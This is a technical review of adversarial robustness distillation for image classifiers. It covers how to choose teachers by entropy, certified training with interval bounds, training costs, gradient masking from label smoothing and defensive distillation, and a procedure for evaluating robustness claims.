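In IBD, the second teacher raises clean accuracy by 0.4 to 1.2 points, changes robust accuracy by between −0.8 and +0.1 points, and multiplies training time by about 1.5. B-MTARD raises clean accuracy far more but lowers robust accuracy by about as much. When Takahashi and colleagues added B-MTARD's balancing rules to joint distillation, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 86.8% and robust accuracy fell to 47.1%. Using two teachers therefore makes it easier to choose a balance between clean and robust accuracy, but these results give little evidence that it removes the trade-off.

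The two labels can also conflict. If the ordinary teacher gives x a cat probability of 0.99 and the robust one gives x′ only 0.6, the student has to change its prediction sharply over a distance of 8/255, which adversarial training is meant to prevent. The combination worked less well for small students, with joint distillation 0.7 points less robust than IBD at a million parameters and 0.2 points less robust at 21 million.

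### Distillation for certified robustness

Accuracy under AutoAttack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Certified accuracy is a lower bound. It is the share of test images for which a program proves that the network classifies the image correctly under every alteration within the budget. Such proofs are rarely feasible for networks trained with ordinary adversarial training, so certified training adds a loss that makes the proofs easier.

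The usual loss relies on interval bound propagation (IBP), which replaces each pixel value x with the interval from x − ε to x + ε and computes, layer by layer, intervals that contain every possible output. If the cat score lies between 1 and 3 and the dog score between 0 and 2, the worst case is a cat score 1 below the dog score, so the bounds don't show whether a perturbation can change the prediction from cat to dog. IBP training raises this worst-case margin. But the intervals are wider than necessary, and training on them alone lowers clean accuracy a lot.

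AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, mixes this loss with distillation from a robust teacher of the same size:

(1 − α) · KL(T(x)‖S(x′)) + α · (IBP loss with hard label y)

The first term comes from ARD, with an ordinary PGD attack on the student and a temperature of 1. The teacher does not affect the certified part. MTL-IBP, an earlier method, has the same structure but uses hard labels in both parts, so comparing the two methods is a good test of the soft label's effect. The table gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent.

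| Images and budget | Hard labels (MTL-IBP) | Teacher's labels (AD-CERT) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.7 / 93.9 | 98.9 / 94.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 78.8 / 64.4 | 79.2 / 65.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.3 / 35.4 | 53.7 / 35.8 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | 36.0 / 27.7 | 40.1 / 28.2 |

The gains in certified accuracy are consistent but small, at most 0.7 points. On Tiny-ImageNet, a run with one setting left untuned reached 27.7% certified accuracy, no better than with hard labels, though its clean accuracy was still over 5 points higher. SortNet, which uses a specialised architecture, has a much higher certified accuracy of 40.4% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

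Adding RSLAD's clean term to AD-CERT and using the teacher's label to guide the attack lowered certified accuracy by 0.6 points on average. Matching the teacher's internal features instead of its predictions lowered it by 3.5 points in a comparison that used the same teacher and training code.

Certification still reduces accuracy substantially. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the teacher had 73.6% clean accuracy and 42.0% under AutoAttack, while the student had 53.7% and 36.7%. But the student's true robust accuracy must lie between 35.8% and 36.7%, whereas the verifier could not prove the teacher robust on any of the first ten images within its time limit.

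### What the teacher costs

A forward pass computes a network's predictions, and a backward pass computes their gradients. Each objective determines the number of teacher passes per batch. The table assumes a ten-step attack and gives the speeds Lee and Chung measured for CIFAR-10 on one graphics processor.

| Method | Teacher's forward passes | Teacher's backward passes | Epochs per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
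| ARD | 1 | 0 | 17.8 |
| RSLAD | 1 | 0 | 10.9 |
| IAD | 2 | 0 | 10.9 |
| AdaAD | 11 | 10 | 1.2 |
| AdaAD with IGDM | 12 | 10 | 1.2 |
| AdaAD with IGDM, linearised teacher | 2 | 1 | 4.8 |

LTD, AD-CERT and the method of Al-Najjar and colleagues also need one forward pass through the teacher, and designs with two teachers need one through each. Labels for clean images can be computed once and stored, provided that random cropping and flipping don't change the images between epochs.

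At these speeds, 200 epochs take about 11 hours with ARD and nearly seven days with AdaAD. AdaAD's target T(x′) changes with the perturbation, so every attack step has to compute gradients through the teacher, which slows training and raises memory use from 4.7 to 26.8 gigabytes.

The linearised version in the last row computes the teacher's scores and one gradient at x, then estimates how the labelled class's score changes during the attack. It keeps the other classes' scores fixed, so the attack doesn't account for which wrong class's score has risen. The training loss still uses the teacher's actual output, T(x′). The measured speed includes a scheme that weights some images more heavily, which adds almost no time.

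Leaving the teacher out of the attack may be the better way to save time. In the CIFAR-100 experiments, AdaAD with IGDM took 11.2 minutes per epoch and reached 30.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. Attacking the student alone reduced the time to 3.4 minutes and the accuracy to 29.3%, which is still higher than the 28.1% that AdaAD reached without IGDM at 10.6 minutes per epoch.

### Setting up a run

1. Choose the kind of teacher by the goal. A robust teacher suits a small student that needs robustness, and an ordinary one suits a run where clean accuracy matters more or no robust model is available. For provable robustness, use a robust teacher and add the IBP loss.
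2. Freeze the teacher and check its accuracy on clean training images. Then attack a partly trained student and check the teacher on those images too. If it is often wrong on the clean ones, keep the hard label in the loss. If it fails mainly on the perturbed ones, label the clean images.
3. With a robust teacher, begin with the cheapest version: ten steps of PGD on the student alone, with a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, and KL(T(x)‖S(x′)) as the loss at a temperature of 1. With an ordinary teacher, use the LTD loss and try temperatures from 1 to 8.
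4. For a robust teacher, switch the label to T(x′) and add the IGDM term. Lee and Chung give that term a weight of 1 on CIFAR-10, 20 on CIFAR-100 and 10 on Tiny-ImageNet. Bring the teacher into the attack only if the extra point or so of robustness justifies several times the training time.
5. Measure robust accuracy on held-out images after every epoch and keep the best checkpoint. Train the same student with hard labels and with label smoothing, under the same attack and schedule, and compare best checkpoints with best checkpoints.

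## Choosing a teacher, and why more robust ones can fail

Lee and Chung found that a more robust teacher often doesn't produce a more robust student. They used RSLAD to train an 18-layer student (ResNet-18, with about 11 million weights) on CIFAR-10. Their strongest teacher, the record network of Bartoldson and colleagues, had 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, but its student reached only 44.07%. A teacher with 56.94% accuracy produced a student with 52.21%. TRADES, which needs no teacher, gave 46.46%, also higher than with the strongest teacher.

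The better teacher had itself learned from soft labels, since Chen and Lee trained it with LTD.

The table compares four teachers, all WideResNets (WRN), a family of wide networks named by depth and width. The "late drop" is how far the student's accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from its best epoch to the end of training.

| Teacher | Weights (millions) | Teacher, AutoAttack | Student, AutoAttack | Late drop | Adversarial variance | Transferable share |
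|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-94-16 | 366 | 73.71 | 44.07 | 5.44 | 0.083 | 0.20 |
| WRN-70-16 | 267 | 64.20 | 50.94 | 0.20 | 0.027 | 0.68 |
| WRN-28-10 | 36 | 63.38 | 41.08 | 7.01 | 0.306 | 0.15 |
| WRN-34-10 (LTD) | 46 | 56.94 | 52.21 | 0.15 | 0.006 | 0.98 |

The students' AutoAttack figures seem to come from the end of training, because ordinary adversarial training reaches only 40.9% in the same study. Early stopping would therefore probably close more than half the gap between the first student and the last.

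### Confident labels and unstable students

The two bad teachers are very confident, even on images altered to fool the student. A label that gives the original class 99% probability is almost a hard label, so it trains the student in almost the same way and encourages the same overfitting.

Lee and Chung measure the resulting instability as adversarial variance. They split the training images into two random halves, train a student on each half with the same teacher, and attack both students on the same test image. If ŷ is a student's prediction under attack, and ȳ is the geometric mean of the two predictions, rescaled to add up to 1, then

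adversarial variance = average of KL(ȳ‖ŷ)

Suppose one student predicts (0.9, 0.1) under attack and the other (0.5, 0.5). The rescaled geometric mean ȳ is (0.75, 0.25), the two divergences are 0.09 and 0.13, and the variance is their average, 0.11. The variance would be zero if both students made the same prediction. The expected loss under attack is exactly the sum of the label noise, the distance of ȳ from the label, and the variance. Using more than two splits raised the variance because each student had less data, but the order of the four teachers stayed the same.

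The table shows only that variance and overfitting go together. A better test is to change a teacher's confidence alone. Lee and Chung did this by mixing the predictions of a good teacher, WRN-70-16, with the hard label. As the hard label's share rose, the variance rose and the student overfitted more, so overconfidence is enough to make a good teacher worse.

### Attacks that also move the teacher

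The last column of the table concerns transferability, which here means how far an attack made against the student also affects the teacher. Let δ_S be the perturbation that an attack on the student finds, and δ_T the one that an attack on the teacher finds. Lee and Chung call a training image a transferable adversarial sample if

KL(T(x + δ_S)‖T(x)) ≥ KL(T(x + δ_S)‖T(x + δ_T))

An image counts as transferable if the student's attack moves the teacher's prediction closer to its prediction under an attack on the teacher itself than to its prediction on the clean image. Suppose there are two classes, and the teacher gives "cat" 0.9 on the clean image and 0.5 under its own attack. The student's attack then has to lower the cat probability to about 0.73 or less. At 0.6, the image counts as transferable even though the teacher still answers "cat".

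Lee and Chung tried 15 teachers from RobustBench. With RSLAD, the student's AutoAttack accuracy had a correlation of 0.90 with the transferable share and −0.22 with the teacher's accuracy. In another experiment, they kept the WRN-28-10 teacher and varied the strength of the training attack. Stronger attacks raised both the transferable share and the student's robustness.

They conclude that a lack of transferable samples is a central cause of failure. This is hard to reconcile with RSLAD, where the teacher labels only the clean image, so T(x + δ_S) cannot affect the student. The share of samples that transfer also depends on the student, since an overfitted student may produce attacks that transfer less. It seems safer to treat this share as a symptom of the teacher's confidence.

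An experiment on subsets of the training images gives only modest support for the causal claim. Lee and Chung trained a student of the strongest teacher on all the images for 90 epochs, then continued training it on only some of them.

| Images used after epoch 90 | Number | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50,000 | 84.28 | 44.42 |
| Non-transferable only | 45,161 | 83.93 | 43.05 |
| Transferable only | 4,839 | 80.70 | 44.00 |

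Training on fewer than a tenth of the images gave nearly as much robustness as training on the full set, and slightly more than training on the other nine-tenths. But dropping the non-transferable images did not help, and no run used 4,839 randomly chosen images as a comparison to show how much transferability itself contributed.

### Weighting images by the teacher's entropy

Since discarding images costs accuracy, Lee and Chung reweight them instead. Their method, sample-wise adaptive adversarial distillation (SAAD), multiplies each image's loss by the entropy of the teacher's prediction on the perturbed image:

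wᵢ = H(T(xᵢ + δ_S,ᵢ))

A prediction of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) gets a weight of 0.90, and one of (0.99, 0.005, 0.005) gets 0.06. Entropy replaces the transferability test, which would require attacking the teacher separately for every image. It is a fair substitute because a transferable image has higher entropy than a non-transferable one in about 77% of random pairs.

The mathematical argument for using entropy is much weaker. Lee and Chung prove that the left side of the KL test minus the right side is at least H(T(x + δ_S)) + log m, where m is the smallest class probability in T(x + δ_T). They concede that this bound can be uninformative for overconfident teachers, but it is never positive for any teacher, because with K classes the entropy is at most log K and m is at most 1/K.

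The full method applies these weights to the AdaAD loss with the IGDM term. It also averages the student's weights over the second half of training. The table gives the student's accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Data set and teacher's robust accuracy | TRADES, no teacher | RSLAD | AdaAD with IGDM | SAAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 73.7% | 46.46 | 44.42 | 44.94 | 50.34 |
| CIFAR-10, 63.4% | 46.46 | 40.57 | 44.76 | 50.35 |
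| CIFAR-10, 57.7% (a larger LTD network) | 46.46 | 50.58 | 52.55 | 52.69 |
| CIFAR-100, 42.7% | 22.32 | 22.66 | 24.81 | 27.58 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 31.3% | 13.33 | 21.42 | 22.52 | 23.42 |

SAAD helps a lot when the teacher is overconfident but hardly at all when the teacher is suitable. Some of the gain comes from weight averaging. With the 63.4% teacher, it raised IGDM from 44.8% to 48.2% without any reweighting, about three-fifths of the difference between IGDM and SAAD. Weighting by the teacher's entropy on the clean image reached only 47.9%, so the response to the attack carries useful information.

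Early stopping would shrink the gain further. With the strongest teacher, PGD accuracy at the end of training was 47.2% for RSLAD and 53.4% for SAAD, a gap of 6.2 points. Adding back the accuracy each method lost after its peak gives roughly 52.6% and 54.3%, a gap of less than two points.

Changing the teacher, where possible, is a better remedy than reweighting. ARD, the distillation method that needs the least compute, reached 50.8% with the WRN-34-10 LTD teacher, slightly more than SAAD reached with the strongest teacher.

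A variant, SAAD-C, also trains the student to match the teacher on clean images, mainly those where the teacher is confident under attack. With the 63.4% teacher, it raised clean accuracy from 83.7% to 86.4% and lowered robust accuracy by 0.6 points. The weight of this extra term needs to be chosen carefully, because raising it from 0.2 to 0.3 lowered the student's robust accuracy from 49.7% to 42.7%.

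### Images that small networks cannot learn robustly

The same two researchers looked for a deeper cause in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (ICML 2026). They propose that the damage comes from certain training images that the student cannot learn robustly but on which some teachers are still confident.

To find these images, they trained 60 models of each network type on CIFAR-10, using six training methods (ordinary adversarial training, TRADES, and ARD with each of the four teachers in the first table) with ten random starting points each. They took each model from its epoch of best robust test accuracy, before overfitting set in, and attacked all the training images with ten-step PGD. An image counts as robustly unlearnable if all 60 models misclassify it under attack, and as learnable if all 60 classify it correctly. For ResNet-18, 5,217 images were unlearnable and 21,899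 learnable, with the rest in between.

The last two columns of the table give the number of unlearnable images for a single training method.

| Network | All 60 models | Hard labels | ARD with the LTD teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 8,979 | 13,898 | 11,926 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 8,360 | 10,464 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1,697 | 2,816 | 9,744 |
| WRN-34-10 | 1,559 | 2,608 | 9,682 |

The set of unlearnable images shrinks as networks grow, so whether an image is learnable depends on the network as well as the image. It also depends on the attack budget. For ResNet-18, 38 images were unlearnable at a budget of 2/255 and 7,865 at 10/255.

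*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* attributes the shrinkage to the fact that larger networks can represent more robust features. The columns for single methods suggest that memorisation also plays a part. From the smallest network to the largest, the count falls by 81% with hard labels but by only 19% with the LTD teacher. If size alone decided which images a network could learn, the two counts should fall by similar amounts. A large network trained with hard labels may have memorised many of these images by its best epoch, and fitting a training image does not show that the network has found a robust feature in it.

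The evidence that these images drive overfitting is stronger. Giving them random labels, as described earlier, left the decline in robust test accuracy unchanged, but giving random labels to the same number of learnable images did serious damage. The gains from DPLS, which softens the labels of hard images, also fit this explanation.

Another experiment tracked the test images that a network classified robustly at its best epoch but not at the end of training. Under ordinary adversarial training, these made up 10.2% of the test set. The final network still classified more than 95% of them correctly without an attack, so it had kept the features that identify them but had become more vulnerable to attack.

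The choice of teacher checkpoint can affect the student's overfitting even when the architecture stays the same. In a self-distillation experiment, researchers trained a ResNet-18 with hard labels, saved it at its best and last epochs, and used each checkpoint to teach a new ResNet-18. The best checkpoint reduced overfitting in its student, while the last checkpoint increased it.

### A student that cannot see one feature

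The paper explains these results with a small mathematical model. Each input consists of several patches, one with the signal and the rest with random noise. The signal is a feature u in learnable examples and a different feature v in unlearnable ones, and in both cases its sign gives the class. The student is a two-layer network whose weights must stay perpendicular to v, so v cannot affect its output.

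Both teachers in the model are robust, and both are confident on learnable examples. On unlearnable ones, the "good" teacher gives each class a probability of exactly 50%, while the "bad" teacher is confident and correct because it has access to v. The "bad" teacher is bad only for this student, which cannot use v.

Two theorems describe robust test error for high-dimensional inputs, and both hold with high probability. In the first, which covers hard labels, the error approaches zero if every training example is learnable, but a few unlearnable examples are enough to keep it at about one half or higher, which is no better than guessing. In the second, which covers distillation with those unlearnable examples present, the good teacher brings the error close to zero and the bad teacher leaves it at about one half or higher. The student learns u in every case, so the high errors have another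 cause.

The proof follows the gradients through training.

1. The student learns u early. Its scores on learnable examples rise, and their gradients fade.
2. On an unlearnable example, the student sees only noise, so its score starts near zero and it predicts about 50%. The hard label asks for 100%. The gradient p − q is therefore about −0.5, and it persists until the score rises.
3. Only the noise patches can raise that score, so the weights grow along the noise. The network cubes its responses, which makes the growth accelerate until the student has memorised the noise in at least one example.
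4. At test time, an attacker can add a little of the memorised noise pattern to a new example and outweigh u.
5. The bad teacher's label is so close to a hard label that the gradients differ by an exponentially small amount, and the same steps follow. The good teacher asks for 50%, which the student already predicts, so there is almost no gradient to drive memorisation.

The guarantee for the good teacher holds only up to a certain training time, but that time is longer than memorisation takes in the other cases.

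This highly simplified model assumes two classes, total blindness to v, and a teacher that labels the clean input. It allows only a few unlearnable examples, far fewer than the tenth of CIFAR-10 that ResNet-18 cannot learn, and it measures test error only on learnable examples.

The most questionable simplification is that the training attack can alter only the signal patch, while the test attack can alter every patch. The paper argues that failure under this limited training attack shows the labels to be at fault. But nothing in the simplified training discourages sensitivity to noise patches, whereas an ordinary PGD attack would exploit that sensitivity, and training on the resulting examples would discourage it. The theorems therefore describe a mechanism that could operate in real networks, and the evidence that it does comes from experiments.

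One of those experiments replaced up to 20% of a set of learnable CIFAR-10 images with unlearnable ones. As the share of unlearnable images grew, students trained with either hard labels or the 63.4% teacher overfitted more. With the LTD teacher, robust test accuracy stayed steady and robust training accuracy stayed below 100%, as one would expect if the student was not fitting the unlearnable images.

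### Ranking teachers by entropy

If confident labels on unlearnable images cause the damage, a teacher's entropy on those images should predict how well it teaches. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* turns this into a selection rule. Training 60 models to find the unlearnable images would take too much compute, so the rule instead uses the images that a single adversarially trained model gets wrong under attack at its best epoch. It then averages the teacher's entropy on the attacked versions of those images.

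Across 19 robust CIFAR-10 teachers, this average correlated above 0.9 with the student's final robust accuracy. It made little difference whether the reference model came from ordinary adversarial training or TRADES. The teacher's own clean and robust accuracy were poor predictors.

The researchers also compared two large teachers across five distillation methods. One had an average entropy of 0.059, equivalent to putting about 99% on one class. The other, an LTD network, had an average entropy of 1.882, roughly equivalent to giving one class 45% and splitting the rest evenly among the other nine. The maximum for ten classes is 2.30. Each entry gives the student's final AutoAttack accuracy, then the late drop in PGD accuracy.

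| Method | Low-entropy teacher | High-entropy teacher |
|---|---|---|
| ARD | 40.07 / 8.04 | 49.62 / 0.40 |
| IAD | 40.49 / 7.62 | 48.66 / 0.71 |
| RSLAD | 38.40 / 7.42 | 49.86 / 0.31 |
| AdaAD | 40.51 / 8.03 | 52.08 / 0.50 |
| AdaAD with IGDM | 43.91 / 5.06 | 52.73 / 0.71 |
| Average | 40.68 / 7.23 | 50.59 / 0.53 |

Even the weakest method with the high-entropy teacher beat the strongest one with the low-entropy teacher, so the choice of teacher mattered more than the choice of method. As with SAAD, much of the difference comes from overfitting. Final PGD accuracy averaged 42.5% with the low-entropy teacher and 55.0% with the high-entropy one, a gap of 12.5 points. At the students' best epochs, the averages would be about 49.7% and 55.5%, a gap of 5.8 points.

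The rule works less well at small budgets. The next table gives the student's robust accuracy at budgets of 2/255 and 8/255 for each of the four teachers in the first table.

| Teacher | Entropy on unlearnable images | Student at 2/255 | Student at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 (LTD) | 1.906 | 80.18 | 55.47 |
| WRN-70-16 | 1.582 | 81.42 | 53.48 |
| WRN-94-16 | 0.872 | 79.89 | 44.39 |
| WRN-28-10 | 0.198 | 79.46 | 41.85 |

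At 2/255, the teachers differ by only two points and entropy doesn't pick out the best one. That fits the theory, since almost no images are unlearnable at that budget.

A newer method, from *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), adds labels on which the teacher is more confident, which seems at first to contradict the entropy account. It searches for two altered versions of each image, one that attacks the student and one that leaves the teacher at least as confident in the correct class as it was on the clean image. The student is trained to match its prediction on the first version to the teacher's predictions on both. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this raised AutoAttack accuracy from 52.02% with AdaAD to 52.46%, but lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points.

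The gain is small, and the teacher had only moderate robust accuracy (54.3%), so its more confident labels may still have been quite soft. Li and colleagues did not test the method with an overconfident teacher, where the entropy account predicts it would do harm.

### How much the capacity gap explains

The older explanation is that a large teacher is too complex for a small student to imitate. Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021) proposed it in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, which introduced RSLAD. They trained a ResNet-18 student with six teachers of increasing size. As the teachers grew, the student's robustness, measured by AutoAttack accuracy at the best checkpoint, rose and then fell, which they called robust saturation.

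| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 49.23 | 50.75 |
| ResNet-34 | 50.46 | 50.64 |
| ResNet-50 | 50.47 | 50.80 |
| WRN-34-10 | 53.08 | 51.49 |
| WRN-34-20 | 56.86 | 50.49 |
| WRN-70-16 | 57.20 | 50.27 |

The fall after the peak is only 1.2 points, and either teacher size or training could have caused it. The two largest teachers came from a different research group and used a different training recipe from the other four, which were trained with TRADES. Overfitting is an unlikely cause, because the students of the two largest teachers lost at most 0.2 points of AutoAttack accuracy by the end of training.

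The 15 teachers that Lee and Chung tested show that size alone cannot account for the much larger failures. Four of them share the WRN-28-10 architecture, yet their RSLAD students scored from 41.1% to 49.6%. The student scored 45.3% with a ResNet-18 teacher of its own size and 50.6% with an LTD teacher that has 185 million weights.

The theory of unlearnable images also explains bad teaching by capacity, but more narrowly: a teacher fails when it is confident about the particular images that the student cannot learn. Even this version does not easily explain bad teachers that share the student's architecture. A ResNet-18 teacher presumably has no robust features that a ResNet-18 student is unable to represent, yet the one above taught badly, and so did the last checkpoint in the self-distillation experiment. That checkpoint had probably become confident by memorising its training images.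 Overconfidence accounts for all these cases, and a gap in capacity is only one of the ways it can arise. Lee and Chung acknowledge that it is still unclear why some robust networks become so confident and others don't.

### A check to run before training

The entropy rule requires one adversarially trained model of the same type as the student. Training it adds little work, since the same run also provides the hard-label baseline for judging distillation.

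1. Train the reference model with hard labels, at the budget intended for the student, and keep the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on held-out images.
2. Attack the training images with ten-step PGD on this model, and collect the attacked images that it gets wrong.
3. Discard any candidate teacher that is less robust than the reference model or often wrong on clean training images. This step is essential because an untrained network has nearly the maximum entropy and would otherwise win.
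4. Run the remaining teachers on the collected images and average the entropy of their predictions. Prefer the teacher with the highest average.
5. If only overconfident teachers are available, weight the loss by the teacher's entropy, average the student's weights and keep the best checkpoint. Compare the result with TRADES, which may do better than plain distillation.

Nobody has established an entropy cut-off for choosing a teacher. In the CIFAR-10 results, teachers with an entropy of 1.6 or more worked well and those below 0.9 worked poorly, but these values depend on the number of classes and the reference model. Only the ranking is likely to carry over to another data set.

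The 19-teacher correlation comes from CIFAR-10. ResNet-18 and a close relative also failed on 6,867 of 50,000 training images in CIFAR-100 and 25,391 of 100,000 in Tiny-ImageNet, so unlearnable images exist there too, but that doesn't show that the rule ranks teachers correctly on those data sets. The rule is untested on larger data sets such as ImageNet and on students kept at their best epoch. The correlation uses final accuracy, so the rule may mostly predict which students will overfit.

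The rule also applies only to robust teachers. When Zi and colleagues replaced the robust teacher in RSLAD with an ordinary one, the student's best AutoAttack accuracy fell from 51.5% to 42.9%, below the 47.9% it reached with label smoothing. LTD does much better than RSLAD with an ordinary teacher, so a teacher that fails under one objective can be useful under another.

Raising an overconfident teacher's temperature would be a simpler fix than reweighting, but it would soften the labels of easy images as well as unlearnable ones. It would also raise the teacher's entropy score without changing what the teacher has learned. It is still untested whether this would help the student as much as a teacher that is uncertain to begin with does.

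## Testing the model and measuring the gain

A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which its two highest scores are equal. Soft labels make a network more robust if they move this boundary further from the images it classifies. But they can also leave the boundary where it was and only make it harder for an attack to find. The test result then improves even though the network is as easy to fool as before. This is called gradient masking, and it has misled researchers about soft labels more than once.

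### How soft labels can hide adversarial examples

Soft labels limit the gaps between a network's raw scores. With label smoothing of strength s over K classes, the loss is lowest when the labelled class leads every other class by

gap = log(1 + K(1 − s)/s)

For ten classes, this is 4.5 at s = 0.1 and 0.75 at s = 0.9, while a hard label sets no limit. In *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) found scores from about −5 to 15 in networks trained on hard labels, and from −0.08 to 0.7 in networks trained with s = 0.9.

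Shrinking every score by the same factor doesn't protect a network, and an attack that follows the sign of the gradient of the gap between scores would take the same steps. The attack works less well when training also changes how the scores vary around an image.

Suppose an attacker may raise or lower one pixel value by up to 8 brightness levels. The lead of "cat" over "dog" is largest at a change of −2, falls to zero at −6, and is still slightly positive at +8. An attack that starts from the original image increases the pixel value, because that lowers the lead, and stops at +8 with the image still classified as a cat. An attack that starts anywhere below −2 decreases the value and succeeds. One random start has a 37.5% chance of landing there, and the chance that ten random starts all miss is less than 1%. The adversarial example is six levels from the original image wherever the attack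 starts, so a report of robustness based on the first attack would be wrong.

The usual attack loss can make this worse. At s = 0.9, a network that fits its labels gives the labelled class a probability of 0.19 and each of the nine others 0.09. The cross-entropy gradient then gives all nine wrong classes equal weight, although the attack only needs to raise the probability of the one nearest to the image.

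### Defensive distillation

An early defence built on soft labels failed for the opposite reason, because its scores were too large. Defensive distillation uses no adversarial examples in training and has four steps:

1. Train a teacher with its softmax at a high temperature T.
2. Label the training images with the teacher's softened predictions.
3. Train a second network of the same size on these labels, also at temperature T.
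4. Set the temperature back to 1 when using the second network.

At T = 100, the second network has to learn scores about 100 times larger than usual to fit its labels. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that the absolute values of the scores added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 in an ordinary network. If an ordinary network's scores would be 4, 1 and 0, the second network's are about 400, 100 and 0. When the temperature is set back to 1, the second class has a probability of about 10⁻¹³⁰, and both this probability and the gradient round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Dividing all the scores by T doesn't change which class has the highest score, so the decision boundary is the same at either temperature.

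Defensive distillation looked very strong at first. With it, the success rate of an attack that completely changes a few pixels fell to 0.45%. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack. A zero gradient would have that effect, because it gives the attack no direction to move in.

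Carlini and Wagner divided the scores by T before the softmax and made two other small changes to the pixel attack. On handwritten digits, the modified attack made the distilled network choose a specified wrong digit for 96.4% of images, changing about 36 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed an average of 45 pixels. They note that the comparison is not entirely fair because they adapted the attack to distilled networks, but the results provide no evidence that distillation helped.

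Their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), introduced an attack that works on the raw scores. To make a network choose class t, it minimises

‖δ‖² + c · max( highest score of any other class − zₜ, −κ )

The first term keeps the perturbation δ small, c balances the two terms, and κ sets how confident the wrong prediction must be. The objective doesn't include the softmax, so saturated probabilities cannot stop the attack. The attack succeeded against distilled networks every time.

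Using raw scores does not fully solve the problem, however. The paper explains that a version of the older pixel attack had used them and still failed on distilled networks. It gave equal changes in score the same importance, whether a class with no chance rose from −100 to −90 or the leading class fell from 10 to 0, although only the second change affects the prediction.

### Label smoothing without adversarial training

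In 2019, Goibert and Dohmatob presented label smoothing as a low-compute replacement for adversarial training. Fu and colleagues tested that idea with a wider range of attacks. They trained a 34-layer network on clean CIFAR-10 images with s = 0.9 and compared it with two adversarially trained networks of the same design. The table gives accuracy in percent with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Smoothing alone | Adversarial training | TRADES |
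|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.74 | 86.83 | 84.92 |
| One large step | 67.17 | 56.88 | 64.87 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 64.01 | 52.32 | 56.12 |
| PGD, 20 smaller steps | 74.83 | 51.24 | 55.09 |
| The same on the gap between scores | 74.10 | 50.73 | 53.69 |
| Score gap, 18 restarts with changing target classes | 25.02 | 50.34 | 52.55 |
| PGD, 100 steps of automatic size | 6.86 | 49.35 | 53.15 |
| Score gap, 20 restarts from deliberately varied points | 0.15 | 49.13 | 52.71 |
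| PGD images made to fool an ordinary network | 8.15 | 85.15 | 88.63 |

Under 20-step PGD, smoothing alone beats adversarial training by more than 23 points, but its accuracy falls to almost zero under the most effective attack. The two adversarially trained networks are only two or three points less accurate under that attack than under PGD.

Replacing cross-entropy with the gap between scores made almost no difference, so the attack loss was not the main obstacle. Larger steps, restarts and different starting points all helped the attack. The starting point also mattered for Carlini and Wagner's attack, which left the smoothed network with 37.8% accuracy when it started from the photograph and 8.5% when it started from a black image. Fu and colleagues say they don't know why label smoothing shapes the scores this way.

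The last row matters most in practice, because that attack needs no access to the smoothed network. The TRADES figure is higher than the network's clean accuracy, so those two numbers can't come from the same network and images, but the gap between the TRADES figure and 8.15% is too large for this to matter. Fu and colleagues still suggest smoothing where someone needs a low level of defence quickly. That seems too generous, since an attacker could train an ordinary classifier and use its adversarial examples against the smoothed network.

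They chose s = 0.9 because it gave the best result under 20-step PGD, an attack the network could evade. The apparent defence became strong only above s = 0.3, while adversarial training usually uses values from 0.1 to 0.3. Adversarial training also makes the network classify altered images correctly, which smoothing alone never does. When the two are combined, some of the gain from smoothing remains under AutoAttack, although tests with PGD alone may exaggerate it.

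### How LTD fared

To avoid the failure of defensive distillation, Chen and Lee keep the student's temperature fixed in LTD, so the student's scores don't suddenly become 100 times larger.

Chen and Lee checked for gradient masking with AutoAttack, which includes Square Attack, a search that uses only the network's outputs. If such a black-box attack lowers accuracy more than gradient-based attacks do, the gradients are probably misleading. But Chen and Lee report only the combined accuracy, so readers can't tell how many images were misclassified under Square Attack after the other attacks had failed. They also report no results for transferred attacks or larger budgets.

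Their temperature experiments are more informative. With the teacher at a temperature of 15 or 20, the students had no robust accuracy under AutoAttack, although they had seemed almost 100% robust during training. Their clean accuracy of over 94% matched the teacher's, which was trained without attacks. The training attack probably stopped finding adversarial examples, so the students in effect received ordinary training.

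Preventing masking therefore requires a low teacher temperature as well as a fixed student temperature. Robust accuracy on the training images cannot show when the teacher's temperature is too high.

### A test procedure

1. Train a baseline on hard labels with the same network, data, schedule and attack. Train two more with label smoothing and with TRADES. If the new method averages the network's weights, average them in the baselines too.
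2. Set aside some training images and measure robust accuracy on them after every epoch. Keep the best checkpoint and the last one. Choosing the best epoch on the test images would favour epochs that happened to do well on those images.
3. Run AutoAttack on the full test set at 8/255, and record the accuracy after each of its four attacks.
4. Run an attack on the gap between scores, aimed at each wrong class in turn. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, use 200 steps and ten restarts. If the method adds outputs or lets the classifier refuse to answer, change the attack to suit.
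5. Run a black-box attack separately on every test image. Within AutoAttack, Square Attack sees only the images that survived the other three.
6. Attack an ordinary network and a robust one trained on hard labels, then test the new network on the resulting images.
7. Repeat PGD with more steps, and with budgets of 16/255, 32/255, 64/255 and 128/255. At 128/255, an attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guess.
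8. Repeat the training from several random starting points, and report clean accuracy alongside robust accuracy at both checkpoints.

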